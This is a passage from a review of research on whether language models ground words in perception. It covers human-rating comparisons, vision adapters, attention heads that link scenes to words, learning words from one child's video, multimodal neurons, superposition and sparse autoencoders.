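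This counts against the strong version of the claim that form alone cannot give meaning. If that version were true, a text-only model should need about as many examples as a model that had learned no language. But directions and colours are unusually orderly, and Patel and Pavlick's "worlds" consisted of numerals typed into a prompt. They did not test whether GPT-3 could find the left side of a room or recognise red under a dim lamp. Most words also don't belong to an orderly space that can be rotated, so researchers have used human ratings instead.

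### Comparing models with human ratings of thousands of words

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025, in *Nature Human Behaviour*) is the largest comparison of this kind. It uses human ratings from two existing collections. For the Glasgow Norms, 829 people rated words on properties such as valence (how good or bad something is), arousal (how exciting or calming), size, concreteness and imageability (how easy it is to imagine). For the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people rated how much they experience what each word refers to through six senses, including interoception (sensing what is happening inside the body), and through actions of five parts of the body, such as the hand and arm or the torso. The analysis covered seven non-sensorimotor properties, six sensory ones and five motor ones, and 4,442 words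 appeared in both collections.

GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 were trained only on text, while GPT-4 and Google's Gemini were also trained on images. Each model rated the words in four separate rounds, following almost the same instructions as the human raters. When the instructions asked how much the model experienced something by sensing or moving, it kept replying that it had no body, so the researchers asked how much "human beings" experience it. The ratings therefore show what a model can report about human experience, and a high score would not mean that the model had that experience.

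All four models' ratings agreed with people's significantly less on the sensory and motor properties than on the others. For valence, GPT-3.5's averaged ratings correlated with people's at 0.90 and GPT-4's at 0.93. But GPT-4's ratings did not fit this pattern for every property, since they agreed with people's more closely for touch (0.76) than for arousal (0.64).

People disagree with one another, so Xu and colleagues also checked whether a model's ratings were less similar to one person's than two people's ratings were to each other. The table gives the number of properties for which they found no evidence of this.

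| Domain | Properties tested | GPT-3.5 (text) | PaLM 2 (text) | GPT-4 (text and images) | Gemini (text and images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-sensorimotor | 7 | 4 | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| Sensory | 6 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Motor | 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

On vision, touch, and the hand and arm, GPT-4 was closer to individual people than they were to one another. A model summarising many people's writing would tend to average out the quirks and lapses of attention in one person's ratings, which makes this result less remarkable. The sensory and motor comparisons used only 105 and 196 pairs of people per property, against 22,730 for the Glasgow ratings. With so few pairs, a shortfall is harder to detect, so the true gap may be larger than the table suggests.

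Ratings on separate properties can miss how words relate overall. Pasta and roses both smell strongly, but people consider pasta more like noodles. Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison with representational similarity analysis, treating each word's ratings within a domain as a vector. For the two OpenAI models, agreement with people was only slightly lower in the sensory domain than in the non-sensorimotor domain, but much lower in the motor domain. For the two Google models, it was much lower in both the sensory and motor domains, with no significant difference between those domains. The steady decline Xu and colleagues describe from non-sensorimotor to sensory to motor knowledge is therefore an average over models that behaved differently.

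Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for the poor motor results. People may write less about the movements that go with things, in which case more writing about movement could close the gap. Or motor knowledge may depend more on having a body, which would support the position that meaning needs experience. Their data don't show which explanation is right.

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, note that what people born blind learn from language about animals' appearance matches sighted people's knowledge on most points, with colour the main exception. Xu and colleagues, however, cite studies finding that people with little or no sight from birth understand colour concepts much as sighted people do. These results need not conflict, because a person can know that orange lies between red and yellow without knowing which animals are orange. Xie and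 Alanwar explain the general pattern by treating a word as an index into a table that a community shares. In their account, text contains the indices and the relations between them, while the senses supply the contents of each entry. However, people born blind still have touch, hearing and a body, all of which a text-only model lacks.

A model may score poorly on a rating task even if it has the relevant information. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* describes evidence that a model's ratings improve substantially after fine-tuning (further training) on some of the Lancaster ratings. The model may already have had relevant knowledge that it couldn't express as a number on the required scale, but the Lancaster ratings also give it information about people's senses that its original training may not have contained.

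### Did images make the difference?

GPT-4 and Gemini generally agreed with people better than GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 did. If training on images caused the improvement, it should be greatest for properties related to sight. Xu and colleagues measured how closely each property relates to sight by correlating people's ratings on it with their ratings for vision. The correlation was 0.69 for imageability and 0.62 for concreteness, but only about 0.01 for taste and 0.02 for the torso. Across the 18 properties, the strength of this correlation accounted for about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's gain over GPT-3.5 and 26% of the variation in Gemini's gain over PaLM 2.

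The models in each pair also differ in their text data, their fine-tuning and probably their size. OpenAI and Google have not published enough detail for anyone to separate these causes. A generally better model could improve on visual properties without having learned anything from pictures. The study's results for taste support this possibility. GPT-3.5's similarity to individual people was 2.79 standard deviations below the similarity between people, and GPT-4's was only 0.05 below. Photographs of food may reveal something about taste, but they are unlikely to explain all of that improvement.

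Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, a more recent, text-only model, performed about as well as GPT-4. They cite this as support for their conclusion that language models still struggle with sensory and motor properties, but it makes the role of images even less certain. More text or better training may be enough to produce much of the gain that the study associates with images.

In *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, a commentary on the study, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) accept that visual training enriches a model's knowledge. They also ask how deeply sensory experience is already embedded in language, and when models with sensory input do better than text-only ones. They propose training separate models on text, images and sounds and comparing how well each predicts human behaviour. This comparison could show what hearing adds, whereas the study compared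 only models with and without visual training.

Newer models still differ from people on some tasks. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeats two experiments from cognitive science with 21 of these models. When people freely list properties of abstract concepts, they often mention sensations, emotions and social situations. The models' lists matched people's poorly, with correlations of at most 0.37. Agreement was better when the models rated concepts on given scales, and it rose with model size. The concepts were abstract, so this isn't a direct replication of the 2025 study, but the results suggest that high agreement on ratings can overstate how similarly a model and a person describe a concept when nobody tells them which properties to consider. The researchers also found internal features related to the senses, inner states and social life in Google's Gemma models, so the models may contain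 more of this information than they use in free answers.

### Text-only models and their vision-trained versions

A fairer test of what images add compares a text-only model with the same model after additional training on images. Both receive only text during the test, so any difference comes from earlier training rather than from seeing the answer. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* argues that if the representations of a grounded model and an ungrounded one do not measurably differ, there is little basis for claiming that grounding matters to the question under study.

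Roy, Wang and MacLellan (2026), in *Grounded Concreteness*, made such a comparison using Meta's Llama models. They gave about 12,000 text questions on science, everyday reasoning and other subjects to two text-only models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and to their vision versions, with 11 and 90 billion. The smaller vision model answered 77.5% correctly, against 68.0% for its text-only counterpart. The larger pair scored 85.5% and 78.8%. The gap was widest for questions with the most concrete words. Words of similar concreteness also formed tighter clusters inside the vision models. Roy and colleagues conclude that images help a model understand concrete language.

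That conclusion is hard to reconcile with how the vision models were made. Meta's release announcement, *Llama 3.2* (2024), explains that the company added an image encoder and new layers that feed its output into the existing language model. Meta "intentionally did not update the language-model parameters" while training these additions. *Llama Herd Expands*, a report on the release, concludes that the vision models respond to text exactly as the text-only ones do. If so, images can't have improved the base models' answers to text questions, because the part that answers them is the same in both versions.

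The detailed results suggest that answer format may explain some of the smaller vision model's advantage. On PIQA, a test about handling physical objects, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 35.3%, although guessing between the two options would give about 50%. The instruction referred to the letters A to D, so some of the errors may have been answers in the wrong form. PIQA made up only about 8% of the questions but supplied nearly a third of the smaller vision model's extra correct answers. In a separate experiment, Roy and colleagues asked the models to rate concreteness from 1 to 7 and compared the results with human ratings that stop at 5, which is meaningful only if they rescaled the scores first. The clusters are also doubtful because the researchers measured them on a two-dimensional t-SNE map, which doesn't preserve distances reliably. Until someone confirms that the paired models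 share their weights and repeats the test with identical prompts and answer checking, the study is weak evidence that images change what a model knows.

In *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It*, Yulu Qin and colleagues (2025) compared text-only models with vision-trained versions on questions about scenes described in words. Some questions required taxonomic knowledge, which is knowledge of categories, such as that a dog is a kind of animal. For example, a model might be told that a scene contains a dog and asked whether it contains an animal. The vision-trained versions often did better.

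When Qin and colleagues tested the category knowledge directly, however, they found no significant difference between the two versions. The versions differed in how they represented whole questions, depending on whether the concepts in them belonged to the same category. Qin and colleagues conclude that vision-and-language training left the knowledge largely unchanged but made the models better at using it for the task. Practice in answering questions about scenes could also explain this result. Datasets for vision-language models contain captions, questions and answers as well as pictures, and this text alone could have helped. Training a third version on the same text without the pictures would separate the effect of the text from that of the pictures.

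### Adding sight to an unchanged language model

Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) avoid some of these difficulties in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* by comparing one system with itself. They connected GLM-5.2, a text-only model with 743 billion parameters, to an image encoder through an adapter, a small network with about 50 million parameters, and trained only the adapter. They then asked the system the same questions with and without the images, so size, training data and fine-tuning were identical in both conditions. This comparison measures what seeing an image adds while the model is answering, not how earlier training on images affects its understanding of words.

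On MMMU-Pro, a set of difficult questions about charts, diagrams and other images, GLM-5.2 scored 56.8% with the images and 42.3% without them, while random guessing would give 12.2%. Many questions that look visual can therefore be partly answered from their wording and general knowledge. BLINK tests more basic visual abilities, such as judging which of two points is closer to the camera. On its single-image tasks, the model scored 50.9% with the images and 41.7% without them, almost exactly the rate for guessing.

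Images raised accuracy by 24.4 percentage points on spatial relations and 20.2 on relative depth, but by only 4.1 on locating objects. They lowered accuracy by 14.1 points when the model had to compare how light or dark surfaces were. On questions about several images, the overall gain was only 1.8 points. Lee and colleagues had trained the adapter on single images, and nearly half the model's responses to these questions contained no usable answer.

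The experiment shows how much a large text-only model can do with visual input without changing its own parameters. But the model needed far more help than the few examples in Patel and Pavlick's prompts. The adapter was trained on about 131,000 conversations about images and then on mathematics problems presented as pictures. The encoder came from an existing vision-language model, so it had already been trained on images paired with words. A probe could already distinguish an object from its background at the adapter's output, and GLM-5.2's 78 layers improved this very little. Lee and colleagues infer that the encoder and adapter deliver concepts such as "dog", and that the language model translates them into its own vocabulary.

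## How does a network learn to connect a word with what it sees?

The image encoder that Lee and colleagues attached to GLM-5.2 already connected images with words before their experiment began. Researchers can only watch such a connection form if they start with a network whose parameters are random and test it repeatedly during training. Wu, Ma and colleagues did this with small networks in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2026), then looked for the components responsible for the connection.

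### One word, two tokens

Their main experiment uses CHILDES, a collection of transcripts of conversations with young children. The transcribers also noted what was happening, for example that a dog was barking or that someone ran to the toy box. Wu and colleagues gave each word two tokens. "Book" in a description of the scene is an environment token, and "book" in speech is a language token. At the start of training, the two tokens for "book" have no more in common than a token for "book" and a token for "spoon". If they were the same token, a network could pass the test described below by repeating a word from a few tokens earlier.

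Wu and colleagues trained the networks on the transcripts using ordinary next-token prediction, with no separate reward for linking the two tokens. They trained each type of network five times from different random starting points and saved copies along the way.

The test covers 100 nouns that children learn early. Each test item pairs a short scene description with the beginning of an utterance, and neither comes from the training data. In one item, the scene description is that the child asked for a new book, and the child then says "I love this". The next token should be the language token for "book". In the mismatched version, the child asked for a new toy, but the speech is the same. Almost any object could follow "I love this", so a network that predicts "book" more strongly in the first version must be using the environment token.

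### Surprisal and grounding information gain

Surprisal measures how unexpected a word is to a model in a given context:

s(word | context) = −log P(word | context)

This is the training loss for a single token, now used as a test score.

Grounding information gain is the amount by which the matching scene lowers the surprisal of the spoken word, compared with scenes that mention something else. For a noun v, with environment token v_env and language token v_lan, it is

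G(v) = (1/N) Σₙ (1/M) Σᵤ [ s(v_lan | cₙ with u_env) − s(v_lan | cₙ with v_env) ]

where c₁ to c_N are the test contexts for v (N = 10), and u runs over the other M = 99 nouns. The score for the whole model is the average of G(v) over all 100 nouns.

Suppose there is one context and two mismatched nouns. The model gives "book" a probability of 0.02 after the scene with the book, 0.005 after a scene with a toy and 0.0025 after a scene with a box. With natural logarithms, the surprisals are 3.91, 5.30 and 5.99. The differences from the matching scene are 1.39 and 2.08, so the gain is their average, about 1.73. The word is 4 times as likely after the book scene as after the toy scene, and 8 times as likely as after the box scene. A gain of zero would mean the scene made no difference.

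Wu and colleagues measured the gain in Transformers, the attention-based networks behind most current language models. Surprisal fell steadily throughout training when the scene matched, but levelled off early at a high value when it didn't, so the gap kept growing. Mamba-2, a newer design that carries information forward in a running state instead of using attention, showed the same pattern.

LSTMs, an older type of network, showed little difference between matching and mismatched scenes. An LSTM reads one token at a time and compresses everything it has read into a fixed-size state. Wu and colleagues suggest that it fails because it can't retrieve a particular earlier token by its content. This can't be the whole explanation, since Mamba-2 also relies on a fixed-size state. The difference probably lies in how much the state holds and how selectively the network updates it.

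### How much does co-occurrence explain?

A network might score well on this test merely because the two tokens for "book" often occur near each other in the transcripts. To check this, Wu and colleagues counted how many stretches of 512 training tokens contained both tokens for each noun. At each saved stage of training, they calculated R², the share of the variation in information gain between nouns that the logarithm of this count accounts for.

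In the Transformers and Mamba-2, R² rose sharply at first and then fell, although the gain kept increasing. In the LSTMs, R² kept rising while the gain stayed small. Wu and colleagues conclude that Transformers and Mamba-2 start by relying on co-occurrence and later use richer information, whereas LSTMs learn the co-occurrences but can't use them to make predictions.

R² could also fall in a network that learned every pairing separately and only from co-occurrence. Such a network would learn the frequent nouns first, so R² would rise. As it learned the rare nouns, the differences between nouns would shrink and the counts would predict less. A more direct test would be to remove every stretch of text that contains both tokens for "horse" and see whether the network still connects them, using what it has learned about other animals. Success would be similar to Patel and Pavlick's finding that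 GPT-3 could name directions that none of its examples had covered.

### The heads that carry information from scene to word

Each layer of a Transformer runs several attention calculations, called heads, side by side, and each head weights the earlier tokens in its own way. To find the heads involved, Wu and colleagues multiplied each attention weight by how strongly the loss responded to a small change in it, a product they call saliency. In a 12-layer Transformer, the saliency of the path from the environment token to the position just before the missing word was weak early in training but later rose sharply, most of all in layers 7 to 9.

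A second method, the tuned lens, gave a similar result. It uses small probes to convert the activations at each layer into a prediction of the next token, as though the network ended there. Even late in training, the early layers predicted the missing word poorly. By step 10,000, predictions improved markedly from layer 7 onwards.

Wu and colleagues call a head an aggregate head if at least 30% of its saliency lies on the path from the environment token to the position where the network predicts the missing word. In one example, the scene describes someone painting a picture of a horse, and the child says "my favorite animal is the". Only head 8 of layer 7 qualifies. It carries information from the environment token for "horse" to the position where the network should predict the spoken "horse". Gather heads, which are mostly in layers 3 and 4, act earlier, bringing information to the environment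 token from the tokens before it.

To test whether these heads matter, Wu and colleagues set their outputs to zero and measured the surprisal of the correct word. For comparison, they did the same to an equal number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

| Training step | Aggregate heads found per context | Surprisal, intact network | Surprisal without random heads | Surprisal without aggregate heads |
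|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.07 | 9.34 | 9.34 | 9.34 |
| 5,000 | 2.28 | 6.38 | 6.39 | 6.51 |
| 10,000 | 5.09 | 5.30 | 5.29 | 5.86 |
| 20,000 | 6.71 | 4.77 | 4.76 | 5.62 |

At step 20,000, surprisal was 5.62 with the aggregate heads removed and 4.76 with random heads removed instead. With natural logarithms, these values correspond to probabilities of about 1 in 276 and 1 in 117 for the correct word. Removing about seven aggregate heads undid a good deal of the training, since the intact network had already reached 5.30 by step 10,000. The number of aggregate heads grew gradually over several checkpoints.

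Removing the gather heads did no harm. Wu and colleagues think this is because the test scenes contain little of importance besides the noun, so there is hardly anything to gather. The gather heads were also selected by saliency, so the result helps answer the possible objection that any heads selected this way might be expected to affect the loss when removed, because saliency depends on the loss.

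The table shows surprisal, not information gain, so it doesn't fully separate the link between scene and word from a general ability to predict the word. Repeating the removal of the aggregate heads with mismatched scenes would help. If the scene contains a toy, these heads should favour "toy", so removing them shouldn't make "book" less likely.

### From descriptions to images

The larger limitation of this experiment is that its "environment" consists of words. A transcriber saw the book and wrote "book", and the network learned to associate that token with the token for the spoken word. This is like learning that *livre* is the French for "book", which Harnad's dictionary learner could do without ever seeing a book. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment can be read as a study of symbol binding, which concerns how symbols become connected to one another. Their interventions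 establish a causal link between the environment token and the spoken word, but the transcriber supplied the link between the book and the environment token.

They therefore repeated the experiment with photographs from Visual Dialog, a dataset in which people ask and answer questions about pictures. An image network called DINOv2 divided each photograph into patches and turned each patch into a vector, which replaced an environment token. DINOv2 was trained only on images, so unlike the encoder attached to GLM-5.2, it had no knowledge of words. They then trained a new 12-layer Transformer to predict the dialogue. For the mismatched scenes, an image generator repainted only the part of the photograph containing the object.

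The Transformer again assigned the correct word a higher probability when the object was present. The gain grew during training, while R² peaked early and then declined. The effect was smaller than with written descriptions, but it was larger when captions replaced the photographs, which fits Wu and colleagues' view that connecting words to visual input is harder. The photograph test also used a partly different list of nouns, including "alpaca", "bidet" and "cello", so some of the difference may come from the words.

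In this version, a head counted as an aggregate head if at least 70% of its image-to-text saliency came from the patches showing the object. At step 20,000, surprisal was about the same whether these heads or random ones were removed (9.96 against 9.95). By step 300,000, it was clearly higher without the aggregate heads (8.96) than without random ones (8.11). The intact network's surprisal was 7.69, so removing about 34 random heads also did harm. With a stricter threshold of 90%, about 13 heads qualified, and surprisal was 8.40 without them and 7.87 without random ones.

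These networks are poor at naming things. A surprisal of 7.69 means they gave the correct word a probability of about 1 in 2,200, although some of that is because some questions allow many answers. The experiment shows that next-token prediction alone can form a link from image patches to words, and that particular heads carry part of that link. This comes close to what Coelho Mollo and Millière require, because training strengthened the heads that pass on information about the object when doing so lowered the loss, and those heads affect the output. But the networks were trained to predict what people said about the photograph, so the objection that they track opinion instead of fact still applies.

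Wu and colleagues also examined LLaVA-1.5-7B, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, and found many heads with the same pattern. This was a case study, and they did not systematically remove the heads to test their effect. Such mechanisms are hard to isolate in large models like LLaVA, partly because it receives images through CLIP, whose vectors already reflect language, and partly because information about an object can end up in patches outside it. It is therefore still uncertain how much large models rely on aggregate heads to name what is in a picture. Wu and colleagues suggest that monitoring these heads could warn users when a model is about to describe something that isn't there, but this also needs testing in models of that size.

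### Learning words from one child's video

Two years earlier, in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) investigated whether simple association is enough to begin learning words, or whether a learner needs built-in assumptions about what words can mean. They trained a network on 600,000 still frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances from 61 hours of video, recorded by a camera that a boy called Sam wore on his head at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The video covered about 1% of his waking life over that period.

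Their model, CVCL, does not predict the next word. It consists of two networks, one that turns a frame into a vector and one that turns an utterance into a vector. Training moves the vectors of a frame and an utterance closer together if they occurred at the same time, and further apart if they did not. For a batch of pairs with frame vectors v and utterance vectors u, Vong and Lake (2025), in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, write the loss for frame i in this form:

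loss = −log [ exp(vᵢ·uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(vᵢ·uⱼ/τ) ]

The product v·u is a similarity score, and τ is a constant that controls how sharply the loss distinguishes between scores. Suppose a frame scores 0.3 with its own utterance and 0.2 with the only other utterance. With τ at 0.07, its own utterance gets a probability of 0.81, and the loss is about 0.21. The full loss also includes the same calculation from utterances to frames.

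The model learns what "ball" refers to from many pairings of frames and utterances. A single frame may show a ball, a rug and a cat, so one pairing is not enough. Across many frames, the ball is what appears most consistently when the utterance contains "ball". Psychologists call this kind of learning cross-situational learning.

In the test, the model was given a word and four of Sam's frames and had to choose the frame that matched. It was correct 61.6% of the time across 22 concepts, compared with 25% for guessing. When Vong and colleagues shuffled the training data so that utterances no longer went with the right frames, accuracy fell to 26.7%, so the model had learned from which words and frames occurred together. CLIP, which had trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, scored 66.7%. Some of its errors may be due to frames that are ambiguous for words such as "floor".

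CVCL performed at or below chance at recognising hands. According to Vong and colleagues, people in the recordings mostly said "hand" while Sam was playing with sand, and the model associated the word with the sand. A child could look at whatever the speaker was holding up, but CVCL could learn only from which words and images occurred together.

LSTMs failed in the experiments by Wu and colleagues but caused little trouble in CVCL, where a version that read the utterances with an LSTM scored 58.9%. CVCL stores the link between a word and a sight in the parameters of its two networks, which place the word and the sight close together. The test by Wu and colleagues requires a network to retrieve something from earlier in its input, which is probably where LSTMs fall short. Their failure on that test is therefore evidence about retrieval from context, not about every way of connecting words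 with images.

### What generalised, and what critics said

Vong and colleagues also tested CVCL on photographs of single objects against a white background, like those psychologists show to infants. CVCL's accuracy across 64 kinds of object was 34.7%. It scored above chance on 58 of them but above 50% on only 16. CLIP scored 99.4%, though it had trained on many images of this type. CVCL's result is less discouraging given that some of the words had occurred only three times in Sam's recordings.

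CVCL did much better with things from Sam's surroundings. Its vector for "stairs" was closest to two groups of frames, one of wooden stairs indoors and the other of blue stairs outside. Recognising those two staircases is a form of referential grounding, but it falls short of knowing what stairs are in general.

Other researchers disagreed on what the experiment revealed about children. In Scientific American's *A Camera-Wearing Baby Taught an AI to Learn Words*, the psychologist Jessica Sullivan, who helped produce the recordings, said the experiment had changed her mind about whether word learning requires specialised mental mechanisms. The psychologist Linda Smith called it an elegant demonstration but not sufficient evidence of how children learn language. The computational linguist Eva Portelance pointed out that it covered only nouns for physical objects.

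Michael Tomasello, who studies how children and apes communicate, made a more basic objection in a Washington Post article quoted in Language Hat's *AI + Language Learning = Whee!*. He compared the model to a dog or a parrot that learns words. The model might learn that a recurring visual pattern is called "doll", but the same object is also a "toy", and he asked how the model would learn "this", "it" or "thing". He thinks a model would have to infer what speakers intend to communicate, which is close to Bender and Koller's definition of meaning. High accuracy at matching nouns to pictures would not answer his objection.

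In *The successes and failures of Artificial Neural Networks*, Bowers (2025) argued that inborn knowledge of language is needed. One of his objections was that CVCL went through its shuffled data up to 400 times, whereas a child lives through each day once and in order. This matters a great deal if CVCL is meant to explain how children learn, but less for symbol grounding, because the network's connection between a word and a ball could be real even if it learned it differently from a child.

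### Later experiments with children's video

The most obvious weakness of the original study was that it relied on one child, so Vong and Lake used automatic transcription to train separate models on recordings from Sam and two other children. On a test of 41 categories, the best models scored 51%, 49% and 43%, with chance at 25%. Another model, trained on videos of Sam that didn't overlap with those supplying the test frames, scored 57.1% on the original 22 concepts. This shows that the original result was not just memory of particular recordings, although the new videos showed the same home and many of the same objects. Training on about three and a half times as much of Sam's data as in 2024 raised accuracy only to 63.2%.

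The child whose model did worst often heard both parents discussing things that weren't in view. Such talk appears to be common. *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used CLIP to score how well speech matched the view from cameras worn by 19 children. Only about 12.6% of utterances matched closely, ranging from about 8% to 16% across families. These are estimates, because the automatic transcripts contained many errors and CLIP missed some matches that people recognised. The results still suggest that the scene descriptions in CHILDES, which people wrote to make the conversations intelligible, are a much cleaner source of word-scene pairings than recordings of what a child sees and hears.

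One response is to help the network find the object. *Objects Before Words* (2026) describes BabyMind, an extension of CVCL that picks out possible objects in the frames around an utterance, tracks them for a short time and matches the utterance to the whole set. BabyMind improved recognition in Sam's own frames and, modestly, in images from other sources.

Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input*, responded to Bowers by training a model called BabyCL on Sam's recordings in chronological order. BabyCL scored 43.4% on the four-picture test, compared with 57.3% for CVCL trained in the usual way and 27.5% for CVCL after a single pass. BabyCL still trains on some moments more than once, because it stores up to 60% of the video and repeatedly samples from it. With storage for only 12%, its accuracy fell to 38.5%, little better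 than that of a simpler model that also replayed old material.

Jiang and colleagues also ran a harder test, in which the model sees two pictures and two phrases and must prefer the right phrase for each picture. BabyCL got both right in 12.9% of trials and the usual CVCL in 11.5%, while random guessing would get both right in 25%. The separate scores for the two pictures imply that BabyCL preferred the same phrase for both pictures in about three quarters of the trials, and that CVCL did so even more often. Jiang and colleagues nonetheless treat BabyCL's slightly higher score as a sign of more stable learning.

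## Why is the information inside a network hard to read?

Wu and colleagues worked with small networks and knew which link they were looking for. A large model produces thousands of activations per token, and researchers usually don't know which ones relate to dogs. The simplest approach is to pick one neuron, which is one number in a layer's output, and collect the inputs that make it large. This worked surprisingly well on CLIP, the model that matches photographs with captions.

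### Neurons that respond to a picture and a name

Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, examined neurons near the end of CLIP's image network. One neuron became active both for pictures of Spider-Man and for the written word "spider". Others responded to a particular famous person in photographs, drawings and images of the person's name, even though a photograph of a person looks nothing like their written name. Researchers had already found neurons in vision networks that detect colours, edges or kinds of object, but those neurons responded to how things look.

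A neuron that connects a name with the sight of what it names seems to be just what a grounded symbol needs. But the same neuron can make the network confuse the written name with the object. When Goh and colleagues wrote "iPod" eight times across a picture of a meerkat, CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%. CLIP also classified an apple with a handwritten "iPod" note stuck to it as an iPod. According to The Decoder, dollar signs on a picture of a poodle activated a neuron for finance, and CLIP classified the dog as a piggy bank.

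CLIP can mistake an apple for an iPod if a note with the word "iPod" is attached to it. A person would know that the note refers to iPods but isn't one. CLIP's mistake is understandable, since web captions probably often repeat the words visible in a picture. But a neuron that responds the same way to the label and the object doesn't distinguish a symbol from what it stands for.

These neurons can also affect what a model writes. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) describes neurons inside a language model trained only on text that respond to particular image content once the model receives images. Changing their activity removed the corresponding concepts from the model's captions.

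Many neurons have no such tidy description. One neuron may respond to dogs, pianos and snow, with nothing obvious in common.

### Three features in two dimensions

The leading explanation is superposition. A feature is a direction in activation space that researchers take to represent one property, and a layer can store more features than it has dimensions if their directions overlap.

Suppose a layer has only two neurons but needs to keep track of three things. It can space their directions evenly around a circle, 120 degrees apart:

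dog = (1, 0), piano = (−0.5, 0.87), snow = (−0.5, −0.87)

The activation is the sum of the directions for whatever is present. To read off "dog", the next layer takes the inner product of the activation and the dog direction, multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. It then applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

| Present in the input | Activation | Inner products (dog, piano, snow) | Readings after ReLU |
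|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Dog and piano | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| Dog, piano and snow | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Nothing | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The interference between any two of the directions, measured by their inner product, is −0.5. This is harmless when only one thing is present, because ReLU removes the negative readings. When two are present, each of their readings is half what it should be, and when all three are present, the layer is in the same state as when none are. The first neuron is at 1 for a dog and at −0.5 for a piano or for snow, so anyone who studied it alone would have trouble saying what it represents.

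Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the features occur together. If each feature is present 1% of the time, independently of the others, then only about 1% of the inputs with at least one feature have more than one. If each is present half the time, the figure is 57%.

Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to squeeze features into fewer dimensions and then restore them. With five features and two dimensions, what the networks learned depended on how rare the features were. When features were common, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. With rarer features, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. When they were rarer still, it arranged all five as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon have an inner product of about 0.31, which is positive,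 so ReLU alone doesn't remove it. The network can subtract a constant from each reading first, as in the formula that *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) gives for these models:

x = Wf,  f′ = ReLU(Wᵀx + b)

Here f lists the true features, the columns of W are their directions, b is the constant and f′ is the restored list.

In a large network, a layer with 4,096 dimensions can hold far more than 4,096 features with little interference between any two, because two random directions in a space of that size typically have an inner product of about 1/√4,096, or 0.016.

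The absence of a "dog neuron" is poor evidence that a network lacks the concept of a dog. Finding a neuron that responds to dogs is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the neuron may respond to other things that nobody tested.

### Sparse autoencoders

If each activation is a sum of a few features out of many, a second network might be able to learn what the features are. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. For an activation x, it computes

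f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The list f contains the strength of every feature in the dictionary and is usually much longer than x. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, so x̂ is a sum of directions weighted by their strengths, plus a constant. Training lowers a loss such as

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term penalises differences between the activation and its copy. The second penalises the total strength of the features, which drives most of them to zero. λ sets the balance between the two terms. Researchers then name each feature based on the inputs that activate it most strongly.

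The features an SAE finds depend on this penalty as well as on the network. In the toy example, an SAE can rewrite the activation for a dog and a piano exactly, as one unit of "dog" plus one unit of "piano". With λ at 0.1, the penalty is 0.2. A fourth direction along (0.5, 0.87) would represent the same activation with a penalty of only 0.1, so training favors adding a "dog with piano" feature if the dictionary has space. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together, no method based only on reconstruction can reliably separate them. In Harnad's zebra example, if zebras were the only striped things in the data, an SAE would probably return a single "zebra" feature, even if the network had built the concept by combining "horse" with "stripes".

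The best evidence for SAEs comes from features that are active for the same thing in different forms of input. *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's 2024 report on Claude 3 Sonnet, describes a feature that was active for mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and for photographs of it, although the SAE had been trained only on activations from text. The feature also affected the output, since the model began to describe itself as the bridge when the researchers fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum. Researchers have since applied SAEs to robot policies.

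The evidence against SAEs concerns whether their features come from the network or from the method. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting values. When the SAEs had a dictionary of about 131,000 features for one part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across different starting values. Features also varied in this way across three language models and several types of SAE, although the type with the penalty shown above was more stable than a newer one that keeps a fixed number of the strongest features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) similarly concludes that an SAE's functional behaviour doesn't guarantee reproducible features.

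Features that only one sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds may still be real. The model may have many more features than one dictionary can hold, so each SAE would find a different selection. But Paulo and Belrose are right to treat the dictionary as a useful way of dividing up the activations, not as a full list of what the model uses.

SAEs also did poorly on some practical tasks. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers reported trying to detect harmful intent in users' requests. Ordinary linear probes were almost perfect, even on requests unlike their training examples. Probes limited to a few SAE features did clearly worse on those unfamiliar requests, and the team moved much of its effort away from SAEs. The test was hard for SAEs because the researchers already knew which concept they wanted and had labelled examples of it, which is all a probe needs. A 2025 paper by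 Peng, Movva and colleagues, cited in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), recommends SAEs for discovering unknown concepts rather than acting on known ones.

An SAE feature that responds to both the word "dog" and pictures of dogs is promising evidence of grounding. The evidence is much stronger if the feature also appears in a second SAE and changing it affects the model's behavior related to dogs.

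### Arbitrary axes

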